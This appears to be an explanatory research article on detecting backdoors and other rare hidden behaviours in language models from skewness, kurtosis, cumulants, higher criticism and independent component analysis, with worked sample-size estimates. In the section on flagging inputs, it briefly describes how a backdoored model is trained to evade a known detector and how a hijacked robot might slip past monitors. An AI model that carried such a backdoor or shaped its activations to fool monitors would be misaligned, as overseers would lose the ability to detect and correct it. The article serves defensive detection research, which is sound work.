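# Higher-order activation statistics as signals of rare or hidden model behaviour

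## What are higher-order activation statistics, and what are they meant to detect?

Higher-order activation statistics measure how lopsided the distribution of values inside a neural network is and how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values. Engineers use them to find the parts of a model that will lose accuracy in low-precision arithmetic, and researchers use them to look for neurons that respond to one specific thing. Their use in AI safety is more speculative. A model can behave well in every test and still do something harmful under rare conditions, because somebody planted that behaviour or because training produced it by accident. If the computation behind it is inactive almost all the time and then becomes very active, it might be detectable in these statistics, even by an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is.

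### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output by way of a great many intermediate numbers. Those intermediate numbers are its activations. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function $\varphi$:

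$$a = \varphi(w \cdot x + b)$$

The sum $w \cdot x + b$ is the neuron's pre-activation, and $a$ is its activation. Common choices of $\varphi$ map negative sums to zero or near zero, so a neuron with a very negative pre-activation contributes almost nothing to the rest of the calculation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron's input weights as reading from the residual stream and its output weights as writing to it.

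A vector $x$ of 5,000 numbers is also a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, and the coordinate axes are only 5,000 of the infinitely many directions in it. For any direction $u$ of length one, the product $u \cdot x$ is a single number, the activation along $u$. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, discuss a widespread hypothesis that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions of this kind. If they do, a hidden mechanism may lie along a direction that involves thousands of neurons or coordinates, without having any one of them to itself.

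### Moments and cumulants

Take $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Their mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$$

and $\sigma$, the square root of the variance, is the standard deviation. These are first- and second-order statistics. "Higher-order" means the third power and up:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

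The third power keeps the sign of each deviation, so a long tail on the right gives positive skewness and a symmetric distribution gives zero. The fourth power discards the sign and magnifies extremes. A value one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, while a value five standard deviations away adds 625. The 3 is there because a Gaussian (bell curve) has a fourth standardised moment of exactly 3.

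NIST's *KURTOSIS*, a reference page for statistical software, uses "kurtosis" for the version without the 3 subtracted, but other sources use the same word after subtracting it, so a reported kurtosis of 3 can mean a perfect Gaussian or a distinctly heavy tail. Kurtosis tracks outliers. People long thought it measured how sharp the peak is, but MathWorld's *Kurtosis Excess* points out that a distribution with a perfectly flat top can have infinite excess kurtosis.

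For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 on nine inputs and 10 on the tenth. The mean is 1, so the deviations are −1 (nine times) and 9 (once).

- The variance is (9 × 1 + 81) / 10 = 9, and the standard deviation is 3.
- The average cubed deviation is (−9 + 729) / 10 = 72, and the skewness is 72 / 27 ≈ 2.67.
- The average fourth power is (9 + 6,561) / 10 = 657, which gives 657 / 81 ≈ 8.11, and an excess kurtosis of about 5.11.

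The one outlier accounts for 90% of the variance and 99.9% of the sum of fourth-power deviations from the mean. Another neuron might output −2 on five inputs and 4 on the other five. It would have the same mean of 1 and variance of 9, but its skewness would be 0 and its excess kurtosis −2. A detector that records only means and variances cannot distinguish the two neurons.

Cumulants repackage the same information in a form that is easier to calculate with. For a single variable the first four are

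$$\kappa_1 = \mu, \quad \kappa_2 = \sigma^2, \quad \kappa_3 = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3], \quad \kappa_4 = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4] - 3\sigma^4$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Skewness is $\kappa_3/\sigma^3$ and excess kurtosis is $\kappa_4/\sigma^4$; for the neuron with the outlier, $\kappa_4$ is 657 − 243 = 414, and 414 / 81 again gives 5.11. Two properties make cumulants useful. When independent quantities add up, their cumulants add up too. And for a Gaussian every cumulant from the third onwards is zero, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, treat the higher ones as a measure of departure from a Gaussian. They use cumulants to approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer without running any inputs through the network, partly with rare catastrophic outputs in mind.

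Cumulants also exist for whole vectors. The second-order ones form the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the third-order ones do the same for every triple. With 5,000 coordinates, there are 25 million second-order entries and 125 billion third-order entries. This is a practical reason most work applies skewness and kurtosis to one list of numbers at a time.

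### Three calculations called "activation kurtosis"

The activations of one layer can be arranged as a block of numbers with three axes: texts, tokens within a text, and coordinates of the vector at each token. Researchers have computed kurtosis along each of these axes, often under the same name, but the results mean different things.

*Kurtosis across inputs* is computed for one neuron or direction over many inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compute it, along with skewness, for each neuron's pre-activation over 100 million tokens. They interpret high values of both as a sign that the pre-activation is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as they would expect if the neuron activates only when a specific feature is present. This calculation matches the idea of a rare, strong response most directly. It gives one number per neuron for the whole dataset, so finding which tokens produced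 the extreme values takes a separate step.

*Kurtosis across coordinates* uses the entries of one activation vector, from a single input, as the sample. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) defines it for every layer and token position. *CLASP* (2026), which is about defending against inputs that corrupt a model's internal state, computes skewness and excess kurtosis over a vector of 5,120 numbers at every token. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrate it with the vector at the last token of "Lilly saw a big red apple!"

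High kurtosis means that a few coordinates dominate the vector. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why that should be surprising. Every operation that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, so one could rotate the coordinate system and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's function. Features therefore have no reason to line up with coordinates. A feature in a random direction spreads over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude on each, and a sum of such features has coordinates that look like draws from a Gaussian. The kurtosis of that sum should be 3, and Elhage and colleagues measure almost exactly 3 after applying a random rotation to real activations.

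By the same argument, the calculation can miss a hidden mechanism that writes along an ordinary, unaligned direction. Such a mechanism adds a little to every coordinate, so in the idealised case kurtosis across coordinates stays at 3 however strongly the mechanism activates.

*Kurtosis across tokens* is computed from the values one coordinate takes over a single text, and could in principle detect when something switches on. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the values of coordinate 894 of a vector inside LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on five randomly chosen tokens. They are 8.807, 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029. The first value is much larger than the others, and the skewness is about 1.4. But the excess kurtosis is only 0.1, because no set of five numbers can have an excess kurtosis above 0.25, so the calculation needs longer texts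 to be informative.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses a hybrid: it computes each neuron's root-mean-square activation over all inputs, then the kurtosis of those values across neurons. This finds neurons whose activations are generally large, but mostly averages away a single burst. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) computes "per-channel" kurtosis for one coordinate at a time, so it is kurtosis across inputs if the tokens come from many texts and kurtosis across tokens if they come from one. The abstract of *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) lists "activation kurtosis" among three metrics, but the introduction lists an "asymmetric element-wise Z-Score" in its place. Avrahamy and colleagues compute kurtosis from a neuron's weights instead of its activations, over the scores those weights give to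 each word in the vocabulary.

### Flagging an input and flagging a model

The standard example of a hidden behaviour is the backdoor, a behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in an image, a phrase, or a broader condition. Pan and Tang write the attacker's training objective as a sum. One term rewards correct answers on normal inputs, which is why ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. Another rewards the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger, and a further term penalises anything that would make the model look abnormal to a known detector.

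One of the two tasks a defender may face is monitoring, which means flagging suspicious inputs or episodes while the model is in use. *TMT* (2026), which deals with backdoors in models that control robots, describes the usual approach. The defender fits a detector on reference data, meaning activations and other measurements from trusted runs, and flags whatever departs from them. The detector needs no example of the attack, but it flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning any kind of input that the reference data do not represent, and these include much more than attacks. A harmless but unfamiliar task also departs from the reference data, so the detector would flag it. It could miss a hijacked robot that moves plausibly towards the wrong object, because that behaviour may hardly depart from the reference data.

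In auditing, the defender has a finished model and wants to know before use whether it contains hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) addresses a task like this. An auditor has more time than a monitor and can run the model on any input, but may never come across a backdoor's trigger. A monitor's one advantage is that the trigger is present in the input whenever a backdoor activates in use.

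Which kurtosis to calculate depends on the task. Kurtosis across coordinates or tokens gives a value for each token or text, which a monitor can immediately compare with reference data. Kurtosis across inputs gives a value for each direction, which is useful for auditing a model or choosing which directions to monitor.

Many detectors use no higher-order statistics at all. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance,

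$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference data. It measures how far a vector lies from the centre, in units that account for how much the reference data normally vary in that direction. If it catches a backdoor, that is evidence that backdoors disturb activations. It is no evidence that skewness or kurtosis would have helped.

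Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. To act on the scores, a defender must pick a threshold, which fixes the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that the detector flags. Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce too many false alarms: at a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million normal requests a day would get 10,000 of them daily.

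### The hypothesis

Suppose a model contains a mechanism that is silent on nearly all inputs and strong on a few, and that it writes along some direction $u$. The activation along $u$ is then

$$u \cdot x = g + s\,z$$

where $g$ is the contribution of everything else in the model, $z$ is 1 when the mechanism is active and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is its strength. If $g$ is the sum of many small independent influences, it will be close to Gaussian. The mechanism shifts the mean a little and raises the variance a little, and both changes look just like a slightly different background. The higher cumulants are another matter. Cumulants of independent quantities add, and the third and fourth cumulants of a Gaussian background are zero, so whatever skewness and excess kurtosis remain along $u$ come from the mechanism.

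In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that a rare, strong mechanism should give some direction a heavy tail, so an investigator can look for heavy tails without knowing what causes them. Independent component analysis is one established way to search. It looks for the directions along which data are least Gaussian, on the reasoning that Gaussian distributions are the least interesting, which Avrahamy and colleagues also adopt.

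The derivation depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the mechanism concentrates its effect in one or a few directions rather than spreading it over many. The second is that the background is nearly Gaussian, but ordinary models have outlier dimensions, coordinates with values far larger than most others, for reasons unrelated to any hidden behaviour. The third is that the data include some inputs on which the mechanism is active, which is harder to ensure for rarer behaviours.

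Still, the appeal is understandable, because the usual way to detect a known fault from activations is to collect examples, label them and train a classifier. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) does this for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Its classifier takes kurtosis across coordinates as one input among many and learns from question-and-answer pairs in which the false answers are labelled. The threshold also depends on labels, because it is set where the true positive rate most exceeds the false positive rate.

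Nobody can label examples of a behaviour that nobody has seen, and testers can try only the triggers they think of. A behaviour that appears once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear in a million random tests. Reference data would let a defender set the false positive rate in advance, but not estimate how many real cases the detector misses. To start, a search for heavy tails needs only access to the activations and a set of inputs to run, with no trigger, labels or description of the behaviour. It would give an auditor a ranked list of directions to inspect, together with the inputs that produced the extreme values.

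## How rare can a behaviour be before the statistics miss it?

The less often a hidden mechanism activates, the less it adds to the skewness and kurtosis of the activations. The random error in measuring these statistics depends on the number of inputs, so it doesn't shrink as the mechanism becomes rarer. Below some frequency, the error hides the mechanism's effect. A simple model gives a rough estimate of that frequency.

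### A model of one direction

Take the activation along a single direction, in units that give the background a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the mechanism is silent and the activation is a draw from a standard Gaussian. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is active, and the draw comes from a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and variance 1:

$$X \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(\mu,1)$$

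Here $\mu$ is the strength of the mechanism, measured in standard deviations of the background. Some work on backdoors in image classifiers also assumes a mixture of two groups.

The same distribution results from writing $X = G + \mu B$, where $G$ is a standard Gaussian and $B$ is an independent switch that equals 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so one can work out $G$ and $\mu B$ separately. (They add because the characteristic function of an independent sum is a product, as Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows. Cumulants come from its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.)

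The switch has variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and third cumulant $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-2\varepsilon)$. Its fourth central moment is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-3\varepsilon+3\varepsilon^2)$, and subtracting three times the squared variance leaves a fourth cumulant of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-6\varepsilon+6\varepsilon^2)$. Multiplying $B$ by $\mu$ multiplies its $k$-th cumulant by $\mu^k$. The Gaussian part adds 1 to the variance and nothing to the higher cumulants, so

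$$\kappa_2 = 1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\mu^2$$

$$\kappa_3 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-2\varepsilon)\mu^3$$

$$\kappa_4 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-6\varepsilon+6\varepsilon^2)\mu^4$$

Skewness is $\kappa_3/\kappa_2^{3/2}$ and excess kurtosis is $\kappa_4/\kappa_2^2$. For a strong mechanism with $\mu = 8$, they come out as follows.

| Frequency ε | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
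| 0.1 | 6.76 | 2.10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.63 | 2.38 | 14.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1.006 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00006 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

### Why kurtosis rises and then falls

When the mechanism is rare, the variance stays close to 1 and the excess kurtosis is roughly $\varepsilon\mu^4$, so it falls tenfold if the behaviour becomes ten times rarer. A common mechanism also inflates the standard deviation, which kurtosis uses to scale deviations from the mean. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the overall standard deviation is 2.6, so a typical event is only 2.8 standard deviations from the overall mean.

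Excess kurtosis is highest when $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 1/(\mu^2+12)$. For $\mu = 8$, the maximum is 14.6, reached when the behaviour occurs on one input in 75. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because a few hundred ordinary tests would almost certainly turn up a behaviour that common. Kurtosis also doesn't rank mechanisms by rarity. A mechanism active on a tenth of inputs scores about the same as one active on a thousandth, although skewness does separate the two.

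Excess kurtosis is negative when the frequency $\varepsilon$ is between about 0.211 and 0.789, the roots $1/2 \pm 1/\sqrt{12}$ of the factor $1-6\varepsilon+6\varepsilon^2$. In this range the data form two clusters with little in the tails, so a search for high kurtosis would miss the mechanism however strong it was. Peña and Prieto studied this case in 2001, and *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015) restates their result that *minimising* kurtosis here finds the direction that separates the clusters. If the frequency is unknown, one can maximise the squared excess kurtosis instead, as *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) proposes.

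Even that fails exactly at the two crossing points. Skewness also fails at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the mixture is symmetric, and *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) gives these failures as a reason to combine the two measures. They don't matter for one-in-a-million behaviour, but they could matter to an auditor whose test set happens to contain the trigger in a third of its inputs.

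### How many inputs it takes

Even Gaussian data have some skewness and excess kurtosis in any finite sample. With $n$ independent draws, the standard error is about $\sqrt{6/n}$ for skewness and $\sqrt{24/n}$ for excess kurtosis. In *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*, Jin, Starck and colleagues (2005) test for non-Gaussianity by multiplying excess kurtosis by $\sqrt{n/24}$, the inverse of its standard error. The result roughly follows a standard Gaussian distribution when the data are Gaussian.

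For a million inputs, the standard error of the kurtosis is 0.0049. A mechanism with $\mu = 8$ and a frequency of one in 10,000 raises the kurtosis by 82 standard errors. At one in 100,000 it raises it by about 8, and at one in a million by 0.8, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

To bring the one-in-a-million case up to three standard errors, $n$ has to satisfy

$$3\sqrt{24/n} = 0.0041$$

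which gives about 13 million inputs. That is the average case. Thirteen million inputs contain around 13 events, give or take three or four, so an actual sample would fall short of the mark about half the time.

Still, the fourth moment requires far fewer inputs here than the lower moments. By the same criterion, detecting the behaviour takes about 200 million inputs with skewness, 4.4 billion with the variance and 140 billion with the mean. The last two figures assume that the investigator knows the background's mean and variance exactly. This partly supports the idea that higher-order statistics can detect rare events that means and variances miss.

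In the rare regime, detection requires about $216/(\varepsilon^2\mu^8)$ inputs, so the number rises quickly as mechanisms get rarer or weaker. A mechanism that is ten times rarer requires 100 times as many inputs. For a one-in-a-million mechanism, halving the strength from $\mu = 8$ to $\mu = 4$ multiplies the number by 256, to over three billion. The 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used for their neuron statistics would be enough at $\mu = 8$ and one in a million if tokens were independent. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller.

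### One event against an average

There is a more basic problem with a million inputs. The chance that a one-in-a-million behaviour doesn't occur in them at all is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A rare behaviour affects the model's cumulants over the full input distribution even if it never occurs in the sample. Sample moments are averages over only the inputs that someone ran, so a behaviour that none of those inputs triggered adds nothing to them, even at the sixth or tenth order. Some researchers try to calculate the probability of rare behaviour without observing it, but that takes more than recorded activations.

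Now suppose the event does occur once. Because kurtosis averages over all million values, the event adds only about $8^4/10^6 \approx 0.004$ to the excess kurtosis, which is again less than the standard error. But the event's own value is about 8, which a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability $6\times10^{-16}$. If the investigator flags every value above 6, a million background values have about a one in a thousand chance of producing a false alarm, while the event crosses the threshold 98% of the time.

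Dilution is less of a problem for a monitor that computes kurtosis over one text at a time. A single value of 8 among 1,000 tokens adds about 4 to the excess kurtosis, against a standard error of 0.15. By this calculation, one event can be detected at three standard errors in windows of up to about 78,000 tokens. But a threshold on individual values would detect the same event and also identify the token.

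Moments are more useful when there are many events and none stands out on its own. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, simulated a million Gaussian values and replaced 1,000 of them with draws from a Gaussian of mean 2.04. A threshold at 2.04 would flag about 500 of the 1,000 events along with some 20,700 background values, so it would be useless as an alarm. Yet by the formulas above, the excess kurtosis of the whole sample should be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. That is enough to mark the direction for further investigation, but it doesn't identify the inputs responsible, so moments are better suited to finding directions than to flagging events.

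### Ceilings, outliers and robust measures

Sample kurtosis has a ceiling. For $n$ numbers, the version without the 3 subtracted can be at most

$$\frac{n^2-3n+3}{n-1}$$

which is roughly $n-2$, and skewness can be at most $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. Sharma and Bhandari (2013), in *Skewness, kurtosis and Newton's inequality*, give a short proof of both bounds. A sample reaches them when all its values but one are identical. A neuron that outputs 0 on nine inputs and 10 on the tenth is already there, with a kurtosis of 8.11 and a skewness of 2.67, and it would have exactly the same kurtosis if the tenth output were 10,000.

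Raw kurtosis is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths because its maximum possible value grows with the number of tokens, from about 18 for 20 tokens to nearly 2,000 for 2,000 tokens. Close to that maximum, kurtosis also no longer indicates how extreme the outlier is.

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to single points. Replacing one of 10,000 standard Gaussian values with 100 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 2,500. A software error or a harmless quirk of the input format might produce such a value.

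L-moments are a standard remedy. They use linear combinations of ranked values instead of powers. The second L-moment is half the expected gap between two random draws. The fourth comes from ranking four draws, smallest to largest:

$$\lambda_4 = \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\left[X_{(4)} - 3X_{(3)} + 3X_{(2)} - X_{(1)}\right]$$

Dividing the fourth L-moment by the second gives the L-kurtosis, which is about 0.123 for a Gaussian and always below 1. One corrupted value of 100 among 10,000 standard Gaussian values raises it only to about 0.138. Quantile measures are even less sensitive to outliers. For example, one bad value in 10,000 would barely affect the ratio of the distance between the 0.1% and 99.9% points to the distance between the 25% and 75% points.

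A rare, strong event is an outlier, so a statistic designed to resist outliers will also respond weakly to the event. With $\mu = 8$ and a frequency of one in 10,000, ordinary excess kurtosis rises by 0.40 while L-kurtosis rises by about 0.001. A quantile measure that stops at the 99.9% point hardly responds to anything rarer than one in a thousand. Independent component analysis, the search for the least Gaussian directions, faces the same trade-off. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, note that practitioners usually replace kurtosis with functions that grow more slowly, such as $\log\cosh$, because kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. This is sensible for learning the main structure of a dataset, but seems like the wrong choice for finding something that happens once in a million inputs. A safer option is to compute both kinds of measure and inspect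 the individual points where the two disagree.

### Searching thousands of directions

The calculation so far assumes that the investigator knows where to look, but an auditor usually doesn't and has to test many directions. If 5,000 neurons are tested and there is no hidden mechanism, about seven will exceed three standard errors by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% then raises the threshold from 3 to about 4.3 standard errors, and the number of inputs needed from 13 million to 26 million. Testing a million fixed directions takes only around 41 million inputs.

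These figures depend on the Gaussian approximation far out in the tail, where it is least reliable. Jin and colleagues suggest simulating the statistic at least 10,000 times on data with no signal, though an error rate of one in 100,000 per neuron would need many more simulations.

The penalty is mild only because the list of directions was fixed in advance. Hidden mechanisms may not line up with individual neurons, and testing random directions doesn't solve this problem. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately Gaussian, a result that *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) lists among the obstacles to this kind of search. In a space of 5,000 dimensions with equal background variance in every direction, a random direction typically has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{5000}$ with the right one. A mechanism of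 strength 8 then appears with strength 0.11, and its fourth cumulant shrinks by a factor of 25 million.

The alternative is to have an algorithm search for the most non-Gaussian direction, a method statisticians call projection pursuit. This search can find a non-Gaussian direction even in pure noise. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) reports that all projections of Gaussian noise look Gaussian when samples vastly outnumber dimensions, but that some look non-Gaussian when the two grow together. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) describes such a finding as a fake signal amid complete noise.

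Kurtosis is worse than this suggests, because a single point can dominate it. Suppose a dataset contains a million vectors of Gaussian noise in 5,000 dimensions, and we project them all onto the direction of one of them. That vector's projection is its own length, about $\sqrt{5000} \approx 71$, while the others still look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The excess kurtosis along this direction is about $71^4/10^6 \approx 25$, even with 200 samples per dimension. This is well above 14.6, the maximum for a real mechanism with $\mu = 8$. The artefact becomes small only when the number of samples is well above the square of the dimension, which is 25 million here.

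The theory of independent component analysis gives a similar figure. Ricci and colleagues study data that are Gaussian in every direction but one. An exhaustive search can detect the non-Gaussian direction from a number of samples proportional to the dimension $d$, but would take exponentially long. Efficient algorithms need on the order of $d^2$ samples, and FastICA, the most popular one, needs on the order of $d^4$, which is about $6\times10^{14}$ when $d = 5{,}000$. On patches of real photographs, FastICA succeeded with about $d^2$ samples, which they attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian such images are. In their artificial data, the hidden coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ on every sample, so a mechanism that is inactive on nearly all inputs should be harder to find.

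One defence against fake signals is to search on half of the data and test the winning direction on the other half. The direction that pointed at a single noise vector would fail this test. But a real behaviour now has to occur in both halves, and a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 15% chance of doing so in a million inputs. Even a direction that passes needs inspection, since high kurtosis may come from clusters, outliers or tail events, as *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) points out.

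### The detection boundary

Kurtosis and a simple threshold are only two ways to test for the mixture, and statisticians have worked out what the best possible test can do. In this theory the events get rarer and stronger as the sample grows:

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$$

with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 for the rarity and $r$ between 0 and 1 for the strength. At $r = 1$ an event is about as large as the largest of $n$ background values. Yuri Ingster derived the boundary, and Jin later did so independently, as *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) recounts. In a large enough sample, detection is possible if $r$ exceeds

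$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

and below that no method works. The table translates this into strengths for a million inputs, next to the strength at which excess kurtosis reaches three standard errors.

| Events per million inputs | Boundary for any test | Needed for kurtosis |
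|---|---|---|
| 100 | μ ≈ 2.1 | μ ≈ 3.5 |
| 10 | μ ≈ 3.1 | μ ≈ 6.2 |
| 1 | μ ≈ 5.3 | μ ≈ 11 |

The boundary describes the limit as the sample size grows, so the middle column is only a rough guide. Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples.

The best test for a known $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ compares the likelihood of the data with and without the mechanism, but nobody knows those values for a hidden behaviour. Donoho and Jin proposed a test that doesn't need them, higher criticism, after a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young researcher runs 250 tests and proudly reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism asks Tukey's question at every significance level at once. It converts each activation into a p-value $p_i$, the probability that the background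 alone would produce a value at least as large, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and computes

$$HC = \max_{i \le n/2}\ \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

At each significance level, the higher criticism test compares the share of values at least that extreme with the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin proved that the test works everywhere above the detection boundary.

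This is partly because higher criticism automatically finds the best threshold for counting values, which for $r$ below 1/4 is always near $2\mu$, twice the mean of the events. In the simulation with 1,000 events of mean 2.04, only about 21 events lie above 4.08, but only 22 or 23 background values do too, so the excess is 4.4 standard errors. The more obvious threshold of 2.04 captures half of the events, but the excess there is only about 3.4 standard errors.

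This advantage disappears for very rare behaviour. When $\beta$ is 3/4 or more, which for a million inputs means fewer than about 32 events, taking the largest value reaches the same boundary. For moderate samples, Donoho and Jin recommend a refinement that ignores p-values below $1/n$, because the smallest ones vary too much by chance. This refinement would discard most of the evidence from a single event at $\mu = 8$.

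Kurtosis does worse in theory. Measured in standard errors, the expected excess kurtosis is about $n^{1/2-\beta}(2r\ln n)^2/\sqrt{24}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows for any $\beta$ above 1/2. But the squared logarithm is large at realistic sample sizes, so kurtosis can do better in practice than in the limit. Jin and colleagues found something similar with a different model, in which they added simulated traces of cosmic strings, hypothetical defects from the early universe, to Gaussian maps of the cosmic microwave background. Kurtosis detected the strings better than the largest value did, although the string signal's tails were heavy enough that the largest value should have been the better detector. In one band of the data, kurtosis detected the strings at a mixing weight of 0.070, compared with 0.084 for higher criticism and 0.107 for the largest value.

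This case doesn't quite match that of hidden behaviour, because the strings contributed to a great many measurements. Donoho and Jin (2014) report in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* that on real satellite data, higher criticism was instead more sensitive than kurtosis and pointed to a particular cold spot in the sky.

All of these tests require a known background distribution. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the detection boundary to non-Gaussian backgrounds, but the investigator still has to supply the right one. If the background is estimated from a million reference inputs, the smallest p-value one can justify is about one in a million, so an activation of 8 can only be treated as the highest value so far. Donoho and Jin also report that higher criticism can perform poorly when measurements are strongly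 correlated.

Assuming the wrong background distribution causes the largest errors in the tail. Suppose activations follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance but an excess kurtosis of 3. Values above 8 then occur about six times in a million without any hidden mechanism, so they outnumber the one real event.

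## Why are the activations of ordinary models already heavy-tailed?

The activations of ordinary language models have heavy tails for at least two harmless reasons. Some neurons and directions respond to one specific thing, such as a word or a topic, so they are inactive on most text and occasionally respond strongly. Other extreme values appear at the same few coordinates on the same few tokens, whatever the text is about, and affect which tokens the model attends to. Either kind can look like the rare, strong mechanism an investigator is searching for.

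### Selective neurons

If a neuron does something useful, a second model trained on the same data might develop a neuron that does the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such pairs in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the correlations. They subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the other models' neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with about 4% in the small one.

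Universal neurons had much higher skewness and kurtosis than other neurons in the same layer. They also had large negative biases (the constant $b$ in the pre-activation), which keep a neuron off until its feature appears. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, others to a single letter, and another to medical text. The remaining neurons usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian.

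In the medium-sized model, universal neurons are so rare that if just 2% of the other neurons had heavy tails, those heavy-tailed neurons would outnumber the universal ones. A heavy tail therefore doesn't show that a neuron is probably universal, and the lack of a counterpart in a sibling model is only weak evidence that somebody planted a heavy-tailed neuron.

### Selective directions

A feature spread over thousands of neurons can be selective even if each neuron's activations look Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions of such features.

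1. Centre the data, by subtracting the mean $\mu$ from every activation vector.
2. Whiten them, by computing $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The result has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates.
3. Rotate them, by choosing a rotation $W$ that makes the coordinates of $s = Wz$ as non-Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, every rotation of the data has the same mean and covariance, because $W I W^\top = I$ for any rotation $W$. The choice of rotation therefore depends entirely on higher-order statistics. If the resulting directions are meaningful, that is evidence that the higher-order statistics themselves are informative.

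*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million residual-stream vectors per layer. The standard algorithm often failed to converge. Scaling every vector to length one first raised the number of GPT-2 layers where it converged from 2 of 12 to 8, and a looser convergence rule that tolerates a few unstable components raised it to 10.

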